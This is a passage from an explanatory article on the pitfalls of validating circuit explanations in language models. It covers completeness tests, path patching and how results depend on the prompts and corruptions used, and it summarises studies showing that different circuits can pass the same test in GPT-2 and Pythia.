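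Checking that the listed components are necessary doesn't solve this. Corrupting the three listed voters changes the result, so they pass that test, but so would any of the ten possible sets of three. We can detect the missing voters by corrupting one listed voter in both the full and reduced networks. The full network still has four clean votes and outputs 1, while the reduced one has two and outputs 0. Wang and colleagues' completeness test compares a circuit with the full model in this way, and can also find missing backup heads.

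Three voters are enough to predict the output on these prompts, but the omission matters if the explanation must also predict what happens when someone disables one of them.

Omitting components from a hypothesis can even improve its score. Redwood Research points out that a model may have some components that apply a rule of thumb and others that suppress it. If the rule works on every test prompt, corrupting the suppressing components improves performance. That gain can hide the loss from corrupting other paths that the hypothesis omits.

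A necessity test also needs a suitable comparison. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits of heads and MLPs for six tasks in five models. Disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by about as much as disabling another task's circuit, because the circuits shared most of their components. Circuits of individual neurons were more specific to their tasks but less consistent within each task.

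### Other prompts and other corruptions

A path patching score applies only to the prompts and replacement values used to produce it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show this with prompts like "The organization estimates that 50-", which GPT-2 small usually completes with a larger number. Adding noise to the number before the hyphen and patching the result into head 5.6 lowered the probability of a numerical completion from 88.1% to 82.5%. Patching in the head's output for a different number left it at 88.0%. Head 6.1 behaved similarly. The researchers suggest that both heads help the model recognise that a number is present, but don't pass on which number it is. Noise removes both kinds of information, while substituting a different number preserves the information that a number is present.

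Different replacement values can give conflicting results. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that, for the same neurons, its tests using zeros disagreed completely with its tests using activations from other prompts.

Small changes to a task can also make a circuit fail. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares 136 pairs of task variants across four tasks and three models, including versions of the indirect object task with three people instead of two. Circuits found on one variant often failed on another. In some pairs, neither circuit worked on the other's prompts, which is evidence that the model handles the variants differently. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues address this problem by making the dataset part of the claim, so that nobody mistakes support for a narrow explanation for support for a broad one.

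### Different circuits that pass the same test

Even with the prompts and corruption fixed, very different sets of edges can pass the same test. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a subgraph that could do the indirect object task with every other edge set to zero, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges. The two subgraphs had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each chose the right name every time. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46.

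Removing either subgraph from the full model reduced the model's accuracy to about 46%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two names, even though more than 90% of the other subgraph remained. Each subgraph is therefore sufficient by itself and apparently necessary, as in the five-voter example.

Chen and colleagues argue that several mechanisms coexist in normal operation, which they distinguish from backup heads. But each accuracy test disables nearly all of the rival subgraph, so it can't show that both subgraphs are active in an undamaged run. The search also found a subgraph with only three edges that could do the task. A few edges chosen by optimisation may produce the right name in a way the intact model does not normally use.

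*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) found that differences between circuits can also reflect the search method more than the model. The researchers used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that requires copying a token from earlier in a sequence. Some circuits came from prompts made of rare tokens and others from prompts made of common ones. The edge lists differed, but that alone does not show that the models process rare and common tokens differently.

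To test whether edges found for only one frequency range were specific to that range, the experimenters added them to a core of edges found for every range. The added edges improved performance on the other ranges 81% to 97% as much as on their own. In every model larger than 70 million parameters, edges shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within one range also produced different edge lists. The same procedure did detect different mechanisms in a separate set of small models trained to follow two distinct rules, so the earlier results weren't simply due to an inability to detect them.

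The result also depends on how much of each component the test preserves. Keeping every outgoing edge of each circuit component, instead of only the selected edges, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A circuit can therefore score well largely because of edges it doesn't include. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend testing only the selected edges, repeating the search and keeping edges that recur in most runs, and testing each circuit on the other circuits' prompts before concluding that their mechanisms differ.
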